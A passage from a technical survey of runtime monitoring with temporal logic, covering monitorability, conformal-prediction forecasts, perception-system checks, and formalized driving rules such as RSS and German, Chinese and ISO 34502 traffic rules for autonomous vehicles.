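The part after the arrow holds if a five-second safe stretch ended within the last three seconds. Such a stretch began between five and eight seconds ago, which is within three seconds of the cut-in.

RTAMT returns a robustness value as new samples arrive. It works with Simulink, a common program for designing control systems, and with the Robot Operating System, a framework used by many robots. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured its speed on a desktop computer with a ten-core processor. The slowest version, written in Python for continuous-time signals, took about half a millisecond per sample. For live monitoring, a C++ version was roughly ten times as fast as the Python one. At 25 camera frames per second, the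 slowest version would use just over 1% of the 40 milliseconds available for each frame. With a force sensor that takes 1,000 readings per second, it would use half of the millisecond between readings, and a small onboard computer might not keep up.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also monitored a simulated household robot, using one formula that forbids collisions and a separate formula for each of its perception, planning and control software. They made the planner produce wrong waypoints, and the robot hit a desk. The planner's formula failed before the collision formula did, while the formulas for perception and control still held, which pointed to the planner as the cause. They caution that a fault in one part doesn't always make the whole system fail.

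### Verdicts on an unfinished run

A monitor can return a verdict before the end of the horizon if that verdict is already certain. Many monitors return "true" if every continuation of the run would satisfy the formula, "false" if none would, and "undecided" otherwise. Some divide the undecided cases into "presumably true" and "presumably false".

A monitor can also report the range within which the final robustness must lie. In the ten-second recording, the gap drops below 20 metres at second 2, and the car has until second 5 to restore it. For F[0,3] (gap ≥ 20), evaluated at second 2, the monitor reports the following:

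| Second | gap − 20 | Possible robustness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −1 or more | undecided |
| 3 | −3 | −1 or more | undecided |
| 4 | −2 | −1 or more | undecided |
| 5 | 1 | exactly 1 | true |

If the gap were still 18 metres at second 5, the range would shrink to exactly −1 and the verdict would be "false". For "always", the readings so far set an upper limit on the final robustness instead of a lower one. If a surgical robot must keep its force at or below 10 for ten seconds and the highest force so far is 8.5, the final robustness is at most 1.5. An "eventually" requirement can therefore succeed early but fail only when its time runs out, while the reverse is true of an "always" requirement.

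A monitor can't report that a system failed to act within three seconds until those three seconds have passed. *Synthesizing Efficiently Monitorable Formulas in Metric Temporal Logic* describes a program that takes this delay into account when it infers formulas from recorded runs. In its example, the shortest formula that separates simulated drives with collisions from those without is F[0,3] brake, which requires the car to brake at least every three seconds whether or not anything is in the way. The longer formula "obstacle → F[0,1] brake" separates the same drives and needs only one second of waiting. Users can limit the wait, and the program then looks for the shortest formula within that limit.

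A monitor can check a requirement that depends only on the past, such as "hard-braking → O[0,2] cut-in", without waiting. But writing a deadline with past operators doesn't make the verdict earlier. For example, RTAMT's version of the cut-in rule still reports three seconds after the cut-in.

Robustness can give some warning before a violation. Bartocci and colleagues describe a signal that is allowed to drop below 0.5 only if it has recently stayed at 0.5 or above for a full second. The signal drops twice, and both times the robustness starts to fall less than a second later. They suggest treating such a fall as a warning to take corrective action. But the robustness becomes negative only after the second drop, so the first warning would have been a false alarm.

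### Requirements that a monitor can never settle

A monitor cannot decide some formulas, however long the machine runs. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) identifies which kinds of MTL formula a monitor can settle on runs that never end. In the paper, a formula is violation-monitorable if some monitor never gives a wrong verdict and detects every violation after a finite time. A formula is satisfaction-monitorable if some monitor never gives a wrong verdict and detects every satisfying run after a finite time.

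| Formula | Detects every violation | Confirms every success |
|---|---|---|
| F[0,3] (gap ≥ 25) | Yes | Yes |
| G (cut-in → F[0,3] (gap ≥ 25)) | Yes | No |
| F (stopped and G[0,5] aligned) | No | Yes |
| G (test → F[2,5] (report and F test)) | No | No |

The cut-in rule applies indefinitely, so a later cut-in can always violate it. The formula in the third row can always become true later. The last formula, adapted from an example by Amara and colleagues, requires a report two to five seconds after every self-test, and another self-test at some point after the report. Suppose the machine runs a test at second 1, reports at second 4 and never tests itself again. This violates the formula, but no monitor can ever confirm the violation, because another test might still come. A monitor can never confirm that the formula is satisfied either, because a future test might produce no report.

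To classify a formula, an engineer can first rewrite it so that "not" applies only to predicates. If "always" is then the only operator without an upper time limit, a monitor can detect every violation. If "eventually" and "until" are the only operators without one, it can confirm every success. Operators with bounded intervals don't affect either guarantee, however deeply they are nested. This includes exact delays such as F[5,5], even though they make satisfiability undecidable.

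*Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) uses a weaker definition that only requires a verdict to always remain possible. The self-test formula meets this definition because the next test might go more than five seconds without a report, which would definitely violate the formula. A monitor for this formula is still useful because it catches missing reports. But if a team relies on the weaker definition, its monitor may never detect some violations.

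Amara and colleagues allow the monitor to give its verdict later than the earliest possible moment. No program can always give the earliest possible verdict for every MTL formula. If every run satisfies a formula, the program would have to output "true" before the run began, and no algorithm can recognise all such formulas. For a similar reason, according to the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026), no algorithm can decide for every timed automaton whether the property it describes is monitorable.

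A monitorable formula may also need unlimited memory. For a deadline such as F[0,3], one safe moment meets the deadline for every pending cut-in, so the monitor has to store only the oldest. But the simulated heart must respond 180 to 240 milliseconds after each beat of the upper chambers, and a response can be on time for one beat but too early for the next. The monitor therefore has to store every recent beat, and there could be any number of these in continuous time, though a fixed sampling rate limits how many.

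### Forecasts with a stated error rate

A monitor can use knowledge of the machine to reach a verdict before the deadline. If the gap is 14 metres with a tenth of a second left and cannot grow faster than 20 metres per second, it won't reach 25 metres in time. When no such hard limit applies, the monitor can forecast the signals, but it then needs an estimate of how reliable the forecast is.

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, used a statistical technique called conformal prediction to check requirements during a run. A neural network predicts the rest of the run, and the monitor computes the robustness of the observed and predicted parts together. To measure the typical prediction error, the researchers applied the network to completed calibration runs that they had not used for training. For each one, they subtracted the actual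 robustness from the predicted robustness, so a positive difference means that the prediction was too optimistic.

The monitor then subtracts an allowance C from each new prediction. With n calibration runs and a permitted error rate δ, C is the p-th smallest difference, where

p = (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

With 200 runs and an error rate of 5%, C is the 191st smallest difference. Suppose C is 0.4 metres. If the predicted robustness is 0.7 metres, the monitor clears the run with a margin of 0.3 metres. If the predicted robustness is 0.2 metres, the monitor doesn't clear the run, although the forecast satisfies the formula.

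The actual robustness is guaranteed, with probability at least 1 − δ, to be at least the predicted robustness minus C. If the new run is no different in kind from the calibration runs, its difference is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 191st is therefore at least 191/201, or just over 95%. The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate, but C is then larger and the monitor clears fewer runs.

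Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car controlled by a neural network. During a long left turn, the car had to stay within 2.25 of the lane's centre after the first ten seconds. With 200 calibration runs and a permitted error rate of 5%, the actual robustness was within the allowance in 95 of 100 test runs. The monitor cleared one run that later broke the rule. With a second controller, the actual robustness was again within the allowance in 95 runs, and the monitor cleared no runs that later broke the rule.

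They also describe a method that calibrates the forecast for each future sample separately, which helps to identify the predicate that is likely to fail. This method has to divide the permitted error rate among the samples. For a simulated fighter jet with 200 samples to forecast, the permitted 5% became 0.025% per sample. At that rate, the allowance C is finite only with at least 3,999 calibration runs. The researchers had 5,680, so the allowance for each sample was the largest error for that sample in any run. They didn't try this method on the car, because its simulator runs in real time and collecting data took too long.

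The guarantee limits wrong clearances to 5% of all runs, which is weaker than guaranteeing that 95% of cleared runs are safe. If the monitor clears only one run in ten, up to half of the cleared runs could break the rule. The guarantee also applies only to a forecast at one moment that the engineer chooses in advance. If the monitor makes a new forecast every second, each one can be wrong, so the probability of at least one error during a drive can be well above 5%. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) reports separate results for calibration at a random moment and calibration over a whole episode.

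### When conditions change

The ranking argument assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that the new run and the calibration runs were equally likely to occur in any order. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, but calibration runs from a simulator and a new run on a real road generally are not. The guarantee does not hold for runs that are not exchangeable. If the calibration drives were dry and the road is icy, the forecasts may be too optimistic far more than 5% of the time, and the monitor's output would not show this.

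*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) restored the guarantee for changes of limited size. An engineer must supply an upper bound ε on the statistical distance between the calibration conditions and the real ones. One such distance, total variation, is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any event. For this distance, the correction amounts to replacing 1 − δ in the formula for p with 1 − δ + ε. With 200 runs, a 5% error rate and ε = 0.03, C becomes the 197th smallest difference instead of the 191st. Once ε reaches 0.05, no finite allowance is large enough.

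That bound is easy to exceed. If the car ahead brakes hard in 2% of the calibration drives but in 10% of real ones, the distance is at least 0.08. The forecast errors may have changed less than the traffic did, but showing this would take data from real drives. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extended the method to groups of drones in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*. They acknowledge that ε is often not known exactly in practice and treat it as a setting that makes the monitor more cautious. The guarantee then depends on the engineer's guess for ε being at least as large as the real distance. Both papers tested their methods in simulation.

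Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, instead use a small amount of data collected after deployment to estimate how conditions have changed. They then give more weight to the calibration runs most typical of the new conditions. They use this to learn formulas from recordings, not to monitor a machine, but data from the conditions that matter would also be difficult to obtain for monitoring.

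### Predicting violations on German motorways

A self-driving car also benefits from knowing when other drivers are about to break a rule. In *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules*, Gressenbuch and Althoff at the Technical University of Munich trained neural networks to predict this from recorded motorway traffic. The recordings contain 110,000 vehicle trajectories from six sections of German motorway.

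Three traffic rules were written in STL with past operators. The safe-distance rule, for example, requires a safe distance to every vehicle ahead in the same lane, unless that vehicle cut in during the last three seconds. This rule gives drivers the same three seconds as the cut-in rule, but a monitor can evaluate it immediately at every moment.

Their networks received data from the last 1.6 seconds, including the robustness of the predicates in each rule. They predicted whether the vehicle would violate the rule at each of the next 20 time steps, a span of four seconds. Gressenbuch and Althoff compared this with first predicting the vehicles' paths and then checking those paths against the rules. Their comparison gave more weight to missed violations than to false alarms.

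| Rule | Violated in | Direct prediction | Compared with predicting paths first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 11.47% of time steps | Less accurate further ahead | Better |
| Don't brake hard without reason | 0.02% | Failed beyond about 2 seconds | Better up to 2.4 seconds, then worse |
| Keep to the speed limit | 36.65% | Good for all 4 seconds | Equally good |

Speeding was the easiest violation to predict because motorway drivers rarely change speed much, so a driver who is speeding now will probably still be speeding in four seconds. Sudden braking, the violation a following car most needs to be warned about, was the hardest to predict because the networks had few examples to learn from and because braking without a reason by definition has no visible cause in the traffic.

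The predictions have no guaranteed error rate. Conformal prediction could add one, but the guarantee would mean little because the violation, unnecessary braking, is so rare. A monitor that never predicted it would be wrong in only 0.02% of time steps, so it would meet a 5% error limit without detecting any violations.

### When a camera supplies the predicates

All these methods depend on the predicates being right. Robustness protects against small measurement errors, such as overestimating a gap by half a metre, but it doesn't help if a neural network misses the car ahead and reports the distance to the next one.

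Suppose a surgical instrument's tip must stay in the camera's view, and a network decides for each frame whether the tip is visible. At 25 frames per second, the rate in one operating-theatre experiment, 15 minutes of surgery produce 22,500 frames. If the tip is always visible but the network wrongly reports it missing in 0.1% of frames, independently, then on average 22.5 frames will be wrong. The probability that none is wrong is 0.999²²⁵⁰⁰, or about one in six billion, so the check of "G visible" is almost certain to fail even though the requirement was met.

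An engineer can make the rule more tolerant with G F[0,1] visible, which requires the network to detect the tip at least once in every second. A compromise is to use the counting operator for cumulative time, as in G C[0,24;20] visible, which requires the tip to be visible in at least 20 of any 25 consecutive frames.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm in 15 minutes | Delay in reporting a real loss |
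|---|---|---|
| G visible | Almost 100% | 0.04 seconds |
| G C[0,24;20] visible | Less than 1 in 100 million | 0.24 seconds |
| G F[0,1] visible | Practically zero | About 1 second |

Another weakness of the once-a-second rule is that, after a real loss, a single frame in which the network wrongly sees the tip restarts the wait. If this happens in 1% of frames, there is a 22% chance that at least one of the next 25 frames is wrong. The counting rule loses only about one frame for each such error.

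These calculations assume that errors are independent, which is unrealistic. Neighbouring frames show almost the same picture, so a network that misses the instrument in one frame will probably miss it in the next. Smoke, glare or blood on the lens can last for seconds. Tracking software that carries information from one frame to the next can make an error last even longer.

Suppose the network is still wrong in 0.1% of frames, but its errors come in bursts of 30 frames, or 1.2 seconds. Fifteen minutes then contain 0.75 bursts on average, and if the bursts are independent, the probability of at least one is 53%. One burst breaks all three rules, so the tolerant rules raise a false alarm in about half of all operations, just as often as "G visible". To choose a suitable window, an engineer has to measure how long the errors last as well as how often they occur.

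Yamaguchi and colleagues used the same kind of tolerance for their simulated robot. Its perception software could be wrong about positions by 10 centimetres or more, as long as the error fell below 10 centimetres at least once every five seconds. They could check this because the simulator provides the true positions, which a robot in a real building usually doesn't have.

### Rules for the perception system itself

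Timed quality temporal logic can state requirements on a perception system's output, including the objects a detector finds in each frame and its confidence in each one. In *PerceMon*, Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) built a live monitor for this logic and for versions of it with spatial operators. They connected the monitor to the driving simulator CARLA and the Robot Operating System, and used it on modern object detection and tracking programs.

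In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) introduced spatio-temporal perception logic, which combines statements about space and time. They argue that the usual frame-by-frame evaluation of vision systems is inadequate for self-driving cars. For example, one detector might miss a pedestrian in every tenth frame of a 30-second recording, and another might miss them for three seconds in a row. Both miss 10% of the frames, but only the second leaves the car unaware of the pedestrian for long enough to matter. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also identified a part of their logic that a program can check on stored recordings in polynomial time.

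Some of these checks need no record of what was really there. An illustrative rule, in the notation for metric first-order temporal logic, is

G for every pedestrian p: (central(p) and confidence(p) ≥ 0.8 → F[0.04,0.2] detected(p)).

If the detector confidently reports a pedestrian in the middle of the image, it must report the same pedestrian again within a fifth of a second. A real pedestrian can hardly leave the middle of the image that quickly, so a violation means that the detector or the tracker made a mistake. The violation doesn't show whether the detector lost a real pedestrian or had briefly reported one who was never there. A detector that never detects the pedestrian satisfies the rule vacuously, so finding that error requires a second sensor or a person to label the recording.

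## Driving rules for autonomous vehicles

Researchers have used temporal logic to express both a safety model designed for self-driving cars and traffic laws written for people. In both cases, the formula determines when a duty begins and ends. Whether a drive complies also depends on numbers from outside the logic, such as how hard the car ahead might brake.

### A safe distance and a duty to brake

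The safety model is RSS, which also served as a filter in the search-based tests described earlier. Intel's subsidiary Mobileye developed it to describe safe driving and to settle when a self-driving car is not to blame for an accident. It imagines an emergency stop in which the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. The car behind keeps accelerating throughout its reaction time and then brakes only moderately. The safe distance is

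d = max(0, vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c)),

where v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration, b is the least braking it must then apply, and c is the front car's hardest braking.

*Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety (RSS) Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi et al., 2019) uses a reaction time of 0.5 seconds. It sets the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time (a) to 5.5 metres per second squared, the rear car's minimum braking (b) to 4 and the front car's maximum braking (c) to 10. If both cars drive at 100 km/h, the rear car covers 14.6 metres before it reacts and another 116.5 metres while braking, and the front car stops within 38.6 metres. The safe distance is therefore about 92 metres.

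Their STL rule doesn't forbid a smaller gap, which another driver can cause at any time by cutting in. Instead, it requires a response. Leaving out the limits on the front car, it amounts to

G (↑(gap ≤ d) → not ((gap ≤ d) U[0,0.5) (acceleration > 5.5)) and not ((gap ≤ d) U[0.5,∞) (braking < 4))).

When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car may accelerate by at most 5.5 for half a second. It must then brake at 4 or more until the gap is safe again. A car that is braking at only 3 when the gap has been unsafe for 0.8 seconds violates the rule.

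RSS has a similar rule for the sideways gap, and a car is in danger only if both gaps are too small. Writing the rules as formulas exposed some questions that the original definitions had not settled well. If both gaps become unsafe at the same moment, the definitions imply that the car must respond in both directions. Hekmatnejad and colleagues considered this too conservative and required only one response. They also ended the duty to respond once either gap is safe again, since a car that is too close behind another can become safe by moving aside. They added a rule for recordings that begin in an unsafe situation, because the trigger for a response would otherwise never occur.

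These rules were checked on recorded motorway traffic, with an average of 48 cars per scenario and 6.8 seconds per car. Between 5.6% and 6.4% of cases were violations, depending on the version of the rules. The monitor took an average of 21 milliseconds per run on stored data.

These percentages include violations in which the ego vehicle may have responded correctly, so they don't measure how often it drove badly. In one version, 271 of the 722 violations occurred because the other car accelerated sideways or braked harder than the limits allow. Another 194 occurred because the ego vehicle braked too gently.

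### The assumptions behind the safe distance

Hekmatnejad and colleagues then repeated the check with different assumptions. The table shows the share of violations and, in brackets, the safe distance from the formula for two cars at 100 km/h.

| Acceleration a, rear braking b, front braking c | Reaction time 0.3 s | 0.5 s | 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.75, 6, 5 | 0.5% (0 m) | 0.8% (8 m) | 11% (76 m) |
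| 5.5, 4, 10 | 2.3% (78 m) | 5.2% (92 m) | 15.5% (216 m) |
| 8.25, 2, 15 | 6.7% (212 m) | 15% (244 m) | 23.1% (536 m) |

The limits on sideways movement also changed from row to row, so braking and reaction time don't explain all of the difference. The top and bottom rows are also unrealistic. In the top row, the rear car brakes harder than the front car and has a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But two cars bumper to bumper would collide before the rear one reacted. The formula doesn't account for this because it compares only where the cars stop. In the bottom row, the front car brakes at 15 metres per second squared, far harder than an ordinary road car can.

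The values in the middle row alone range from 2.3% to 15.5%, depending only on the reaction time. Hekmatnejad and colleagues conclude that most drivers satisfy RSS, but note that this assumes fast reactions.

A manufacturer that chooses its own values could therefore improve its compliance rate without changing how its cars drive. A compliance rate means little unless the manufacturer publishes the values with it, and two manufacturers' rates are comparable only if both use the same values. Someone outside the companies would have to set common values, and a single set would not suit both dry and icy roads.

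### From a German statute to a formula

RSS is a model of safe driving and not a law. In 2020, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, set out four steps for translating German motorway law into MTL:

1. Collect everything the law says on a subject. For following distance, this includes section 4(1) of the German Road Traffic Regulation and article 13(5) of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Other rules also draw on court decisions and a legal commentary.
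2. Restate the requirement precisely in ordinary language, so that lawyers can check it. Section 4(1) covers both following distance and needless braking, so it becomes two rules.
3. Define the predicates, such as "in the same lane".
4. Combine the predicates into a formula.

Language models can now draft formulas for the last step, but most of the difficulty is in the earlier ones. In the notation used here, the safe-distance rule is

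G (same-lane and in-front and not O[0,3] ↑cut-in → safe-distance).

A monitor evaluates it separately for every other vehicle within sensor range:

- "Same-lane" holds if the two vehicles occupy at least one common lane. A car that straddles a line counts as being in both lanes.
- "In-front" holds if the other vehicle's rear bumper is ahead of the ego vehicle's front bumper.
- "Not O[0,3] ↑cut-in" holds if the other vehicle has not begun to cut in during the last three seconds. Without the arrow, the three seconds would restart throughout the manoeuvre.
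- "Safe-distance" holds if the gap exceeds a distance calculated from both speeds.

In the cut-in recording from the beginning, the exception ends at second 15, and the gap then shrinks to 19 metres. If the safe distance is 25 metres throughout, the ego vehicle violates this rule, which requires a safe gap at every moment after the exception ends.

The exception is also lenient because the rule places no requirements on the ego vehicle during the three seconds. The vehicle could accelerate towards the car that cut in and brake hard at the end. RSS, by contrast, would require it to start braking after half a second. The neural networks that predicted violations on German motorways used this rule.

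### What the formula leaves to its predicates

The temporal part of the German rules is small. Of the nine formulas that Maierhofer and colleagues print, seven have no temporal operator besides the G at the front. The rule on needless braking is simply

G (not unnecessary-braking),

so the whole legal question is inside the predicate. A program evaluates the predicates before the MTL monitor receives them. It needs a map of the lanes, the outline of each vehicle and a model of braking. The researchers list 24 settings, and only the three seconds for a cut-in appears in a temporal formula. The others include the speed that counts as congestion (2.78 metres per second) and the deceleration that counts as abrupt (2 metres per second squared).

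A mistake in a predicate can therefore reverse a rule without changing the rule's formula. As printed, the definition of unnecessary braking has the form "if the car is decelerating, then …". A car that is not decelerating satisfies this vacuously, so it would count as braking unnecessarily. The "if … then" should be an "and", as in the speed formulas that people got wrong in the ViSpec study. The researchers' program evidently uses the correct version, since about 95% of cars obeyed the rule. The validity, redundancy and vacuity checks would not catch the error if they treated "unnecessary-braking" as a single symbol.

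Maierhofer and colleagues evaluated the rules on more than 2,500 vehicles in recorded traffic, mostly from drone videos of German motorways. Of these vehicles, 62.92% kept a safe distance, 77.92% obeyed the speed limits, and 36.56% obeyed all the rules. Every vehicle obeyed the rules on stopping, reversing and forming an emergency lane, but the recordings contained no situation that tested these rules.

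The low score for safe distance is surprising because the calculation is lenient. It assumes that the ego vehicle reacts within 0.3 seconds and can brake almost as hard as the car ahead. Two cars at 100 km/h then need a gap of only 10 metres, while a car at 126 km/h behind one at 90 km/h needs 42 metres. A single lapse during the recording is enough for a violation. Even so, a self-driving car that obeyed all the rules would drive differently from nearly two-thirds of the drivers around it. Maierhofer and colleagues expect that this need not disturb traffic, because self-driving cars react faster than people.

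### Stop signs, traffic lights and right of way

Junctions matter more for safety than these motorway rules might suggest. In Germany in 2019, mistakes about priority caused 17.6% of car accidents, and turning, reversing or joining the traffic caused another 18.9%. Following too closely caused 16.1%. These figures come from Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, a 2022 paper that adds five rules for stop signs, traffic lights, priority to the right, signposted priority and left turns. The stop-sign rule is

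G (passing-line and stop-sign and not traffic-light → O G[0,3] (line-ahead and standstill)).

A car must stand still in front of the stop line for three seconds before crossing it. The car counts as standing still if its speed is at most 0.1 metres per second, and as in front of the line if the line is less than a metre away. The traffic sign requires drivers to stop and give way, but the researchers set these three numbers.

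At two junctions in recorded traffic, about 90% of vehicles kept the stop-sign rule, but most of the vehicles never passed the stop sign and so kept the rule vacuously. If fewer than half passed it, more than a fifth of those that did broke the rule. Many rolled slowly over the line, and some stopped on it or just after it. In simulated traffic with randomly behaving vehicles, about 18% broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late.

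Maierhofer and colleagues also checked each rule on hand-made scenarios, since recorded traffic may not contain every situation. The five rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, signals from police officers and obstructed views, so a car could satisfy all of them and still hit a cyclist while turning.

### Dangerous scenarios in an ISO standard

The international standard ISO 34502 describes situations in which engineers should test an automated vehicle, an approach that grew out of work by Japanese car manufacturers. For motorways, it combines three types of road section, two actions by the vehicle being tested (keeping or changing lane) and four actions by another vehicle (cutting in, cutting out, accelerating and decelerating) to give 24 scenarios.

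The researchers behind *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* wrote all 24 in STL. These formulas describe danger and don't forbid it, so they mainly use F and U. For a cut-in, the central part is

not same-lane and F (danger and F[0,m] (same-lane and in-front)).

The other car starts in a different lane, its RSS distances to the ego vehicle become too small, and within m seconds it is in front in the same lane. "Danger" must last m seconds. Every scenario must also begin with a period of safety, because many formulas in early drafts held trivially without this condition.

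The researchers tested seven of the scenarios on recordings of German motorways. They left out one with three cars and all 16 that involve slip roads. The recordings contained 32,398 pairs of cars in which danger followed a safe period. Formulas that followed the standard's wording matched 74.2% of these pairs. The standard defines acceleration and deceleration by relative speed, so a car ahead that brakes hard while still driving faster than the ego vehicle does not count as decelerating. Including such cases raised the share to 93.5%, and relaxing the conditions on the cars' positions raised it to 96.1%.

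This comparison shows a gap in the standard's wording. The 96.1% does not, however, measure how well the formulas recognise danger, because the researchers defined danger with the same RSS formula that they built into each scenario, and no one labelled the recordings independently. The number of cut-ins found in the same recordings also varies widely with the definition, from 144, 1,017 and 7,219 under three earlier definitions to 9,364 under the STL formula.

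### A legality monitor on a real vehicle

*Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a live MTL monitor for Chinese traffic law. Each rule has a trigger and a judgement, so the monitor evaluates only the rules that apply at the time. Some Chinese rules contain exact numbers, such as a distance of at least 50 metres on motorways at speeds below 100 km/h. Others require only that a driver changing lanes not "impede" other vehicles, or that a turning car not "interfere" with cars going straight.

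The researchers derived limits for the vague terms from recorded driving, on the principles that there should be no crashes and that the ego vehicle should not cause others to change their behaviour. A car behind counts as disturbed if it brakes at more than 0.7 metres per second squared, a value from a United Nations regulation on brake lights. For the rule against driving on a lane line, they allowed six seconds, because 99% of recorded lane changes took no longer.

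When a car changes lanes, the distance it must leave to the car behind depends on both cars' speeds. The minimum is 13.6 metres at equal speeds and 30.6 metres if the car changing lanes is 5 metres per second slower. A program set this limit by balancing false alarms against missed offences in 767 lane changes. The limit produces false alarms for 160 of the harmless lane changes, or 24%, and misses 8 offences. Yu and colleagues say that a monitor for enforcing the law should avoid false alarms above all, but a 24% false-alarm rate is hard to reconcile with that aim.

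They then applied the monitor to recorded traffic on Chinese motorways and at city junctions.

| Rule | Origin of the limit | Cases in violation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep within the speed range | Law or road sign | 95.06% |
| Keep 50 metres from the car ahead | Law | 84.46% |
| Don't run a red light | Law | 4.19% |
| Don't stay on a lane line for over 6 seconds | Driving data | 4.04% |
| Leave enough room behind when changing lanes | Driving data | 18.88% |
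| Don't turn left less than 3.4 seconds ahead of an oncoming car | Driving data | 1.85% |

The two highest rates come from limits that the law states exactly. The motorways were congested, so most drivers could not reach the minimum speed of 100 km/h or keep 50 metres apart. One offender was driving at 55.5 km/h with a gap of 19.7 metres. A formula that uses an exact number from the law can therefore produce unreasonable verdicts if it lacks an exception that people would take for granted.

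The limits from driving data are not stable either. *No driver, No Regulation?* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, concluded that a driver who changes lanes should be at least 2.3 seconds from hitting the car ahead. The 2024 paper uses the same collection of motorway recordings but gives a limit of 1.8 seconds.

The researchers also installed the monitor on a self-driving commercial vehicle made by FAW Jiefang and staged three violations at a test site: following too closely, cutting in front of another vehicle and driving along a lane line. The monitor detected all three and needed about 1.3 milliseconds per computation. These tests show that it works in real time, but not how many false alarms it would raise in ordinary traffic.

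### When a car cannot keep every rule

An engineer can write an exception into a formula only after somebody has thought of it. The German rule against driving faster than the traffic on the left has exceptions for slow queues, a broad line between the lanes and an access ramp. Rarer conflicts are harder to list. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a scooter rider who fell onto the road in front of a self-driving Waymo car. The car avoided the rider by swerving out of its lane. If a specification joins "avoid collisions" and "stay in lane" with "and", both swerving and hitting the rider violate it. A priority order between the two rules specifies which violation is worse.

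Chang and colleagues collected 19 driving objectives, most of them in STL, and sorted them into seven ranked groups. Avoiding collisions is in the top group, staying on the correct side of the road is in the next, and comfort is in the lowest. Engineers can reorder whole groups, for example to let an ambulance drive against the traffic.

Each objective has a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of objectives ranked below it. In an example with four objectives, where the lowest two rank equally, the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1. A drive scores 9 if it violates the top objective and one of the lowest two. Each weight exceeds the sum of the weights ranked below it, so violating an objective always adds more to the score than violating all the lower-ranked ones together.

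The order agreed with the human choice in 80.9% of pairs in a public collection of 92 traffic scenarios, where people had chosen between pairs of possible paths. A statistical model trained on these choices reached 82.3%, and a typical participant agreed with the overall choice about 84% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. A program that chose a separate order for each scenario reached about 86%, but it had fitted those orders to the same choices used to measure agreement.

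In one scenario, pedestrians walked close to the car. The standard order favoured swerving to increase the distance, but most people preferred the car to hold its course, since the pedestrians had caused the problem. A ranking of rules doesn't capture who is responsible, which RSS is meant to determine.

The wording of a single rule can also change which path is preferred. By default, the whole car must be on the correct side of the road. When Chang and colleagues required only the car's centre to be on that side, the preferred path changed in 69 pairs, although overall agreement fell by just two percentage points.

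Priorities also make test results more informative. The researchers searched simulated scenarios for violations by two driving programs, one with hand-written rules and one trained by reinforcement learning. In near-accidents without pedestrians or cyclists, the hand-written program broke at least one rule in 99.3% of runs and the trained program in 96.5%, which hardly distinguishes them. But the hand-written program's violations were much more serious by the weighted score, where 0 means no violations and 1 means every rule was broken. It averaged 0.470, and the trained program averaged 0.252.

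A planner can use such an order to choose a path while driving. Usually it solves one optimization problem per rule, starting with the most important. Halder and colleagues reduce this to a single problem by encoding the violation levels of all the rules as one binary number. Suppose the order is again collisions, progress, lane-keeping, and the ranges described earlier give each rule four levels of violation. Each level then takes two binary digits. A path with levels 0, 1 and 3 becomes 00 01 11, or 7, and one with levels 0, 2 and 0 becomes 00 10 00, or 8. The planner picks the path with the lower number, which has better progress but worse lane-keeping. Halder and colleagues tested the method in numerical experiments and describe it as scalable.

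Somebody still has to choose the order of priority among the rules. Chang and colleagues mention a Tesla that drove into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. This gave passenger comfort priority over staying on the correct side of the road, the reverse of the researchers' order.

### Should open legal terms become numbers?

Lawmakers often leave terms such as "safe distance" open on purpose so that a court can consider the weather, the traffic and what each driver could see. Setting a threshold instead means deciding the question before anyone knows the circumstances. The Chinese results support this objection to fixed thresholds, since almost everyone in slow traffic violated a fixed minimum speed.

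Maierhofer and colleagues give a narrower reason for the open wording: courts often have to decide with little evidence. They argue that self-driving cars record the scene around them, so exact rules make sense for them. This is convincing for factual disputes, such as how large the gap was, but a recording cannot show how large the gap should have been. Researchers who had to choose a number disagree widely. The table shows the safe distance for two cars at 100 km/h under the settings in four of the works above.

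| Settings from | Reaction time | Braking of rear and front car (m/s²) | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maierhofer and colleagues | 0.3 s | 10 and 10.5 | 10 m |
| *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* | 0.6 s | 6 and 8 | 48 m |
| Hekmatnejad and colleagues | 0.5 s | 4 and 10 | 92 m |
| Yu and colleagues | 0.46 s | 2.1 and 7.6 | 156 m |

The ISO 34502 researchers chose their values to match a German rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be half the speed in km/h. Yu and colleagues took theirs from earlier studies and used them only as one indicator of danger.

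A stronger reply to the objection is that a self-driving car needs a number anyway, because its software has to decide how closely to follow even if the law doesn't say. Lawyers and regulators can see and dispute a number in a published formula, but if it is somewhere in the planning software or a neural network, they may not know that anybody made a choice. Formalization leaves the law open to interpretation, but it shows where an engineer has chosen an interpretation.

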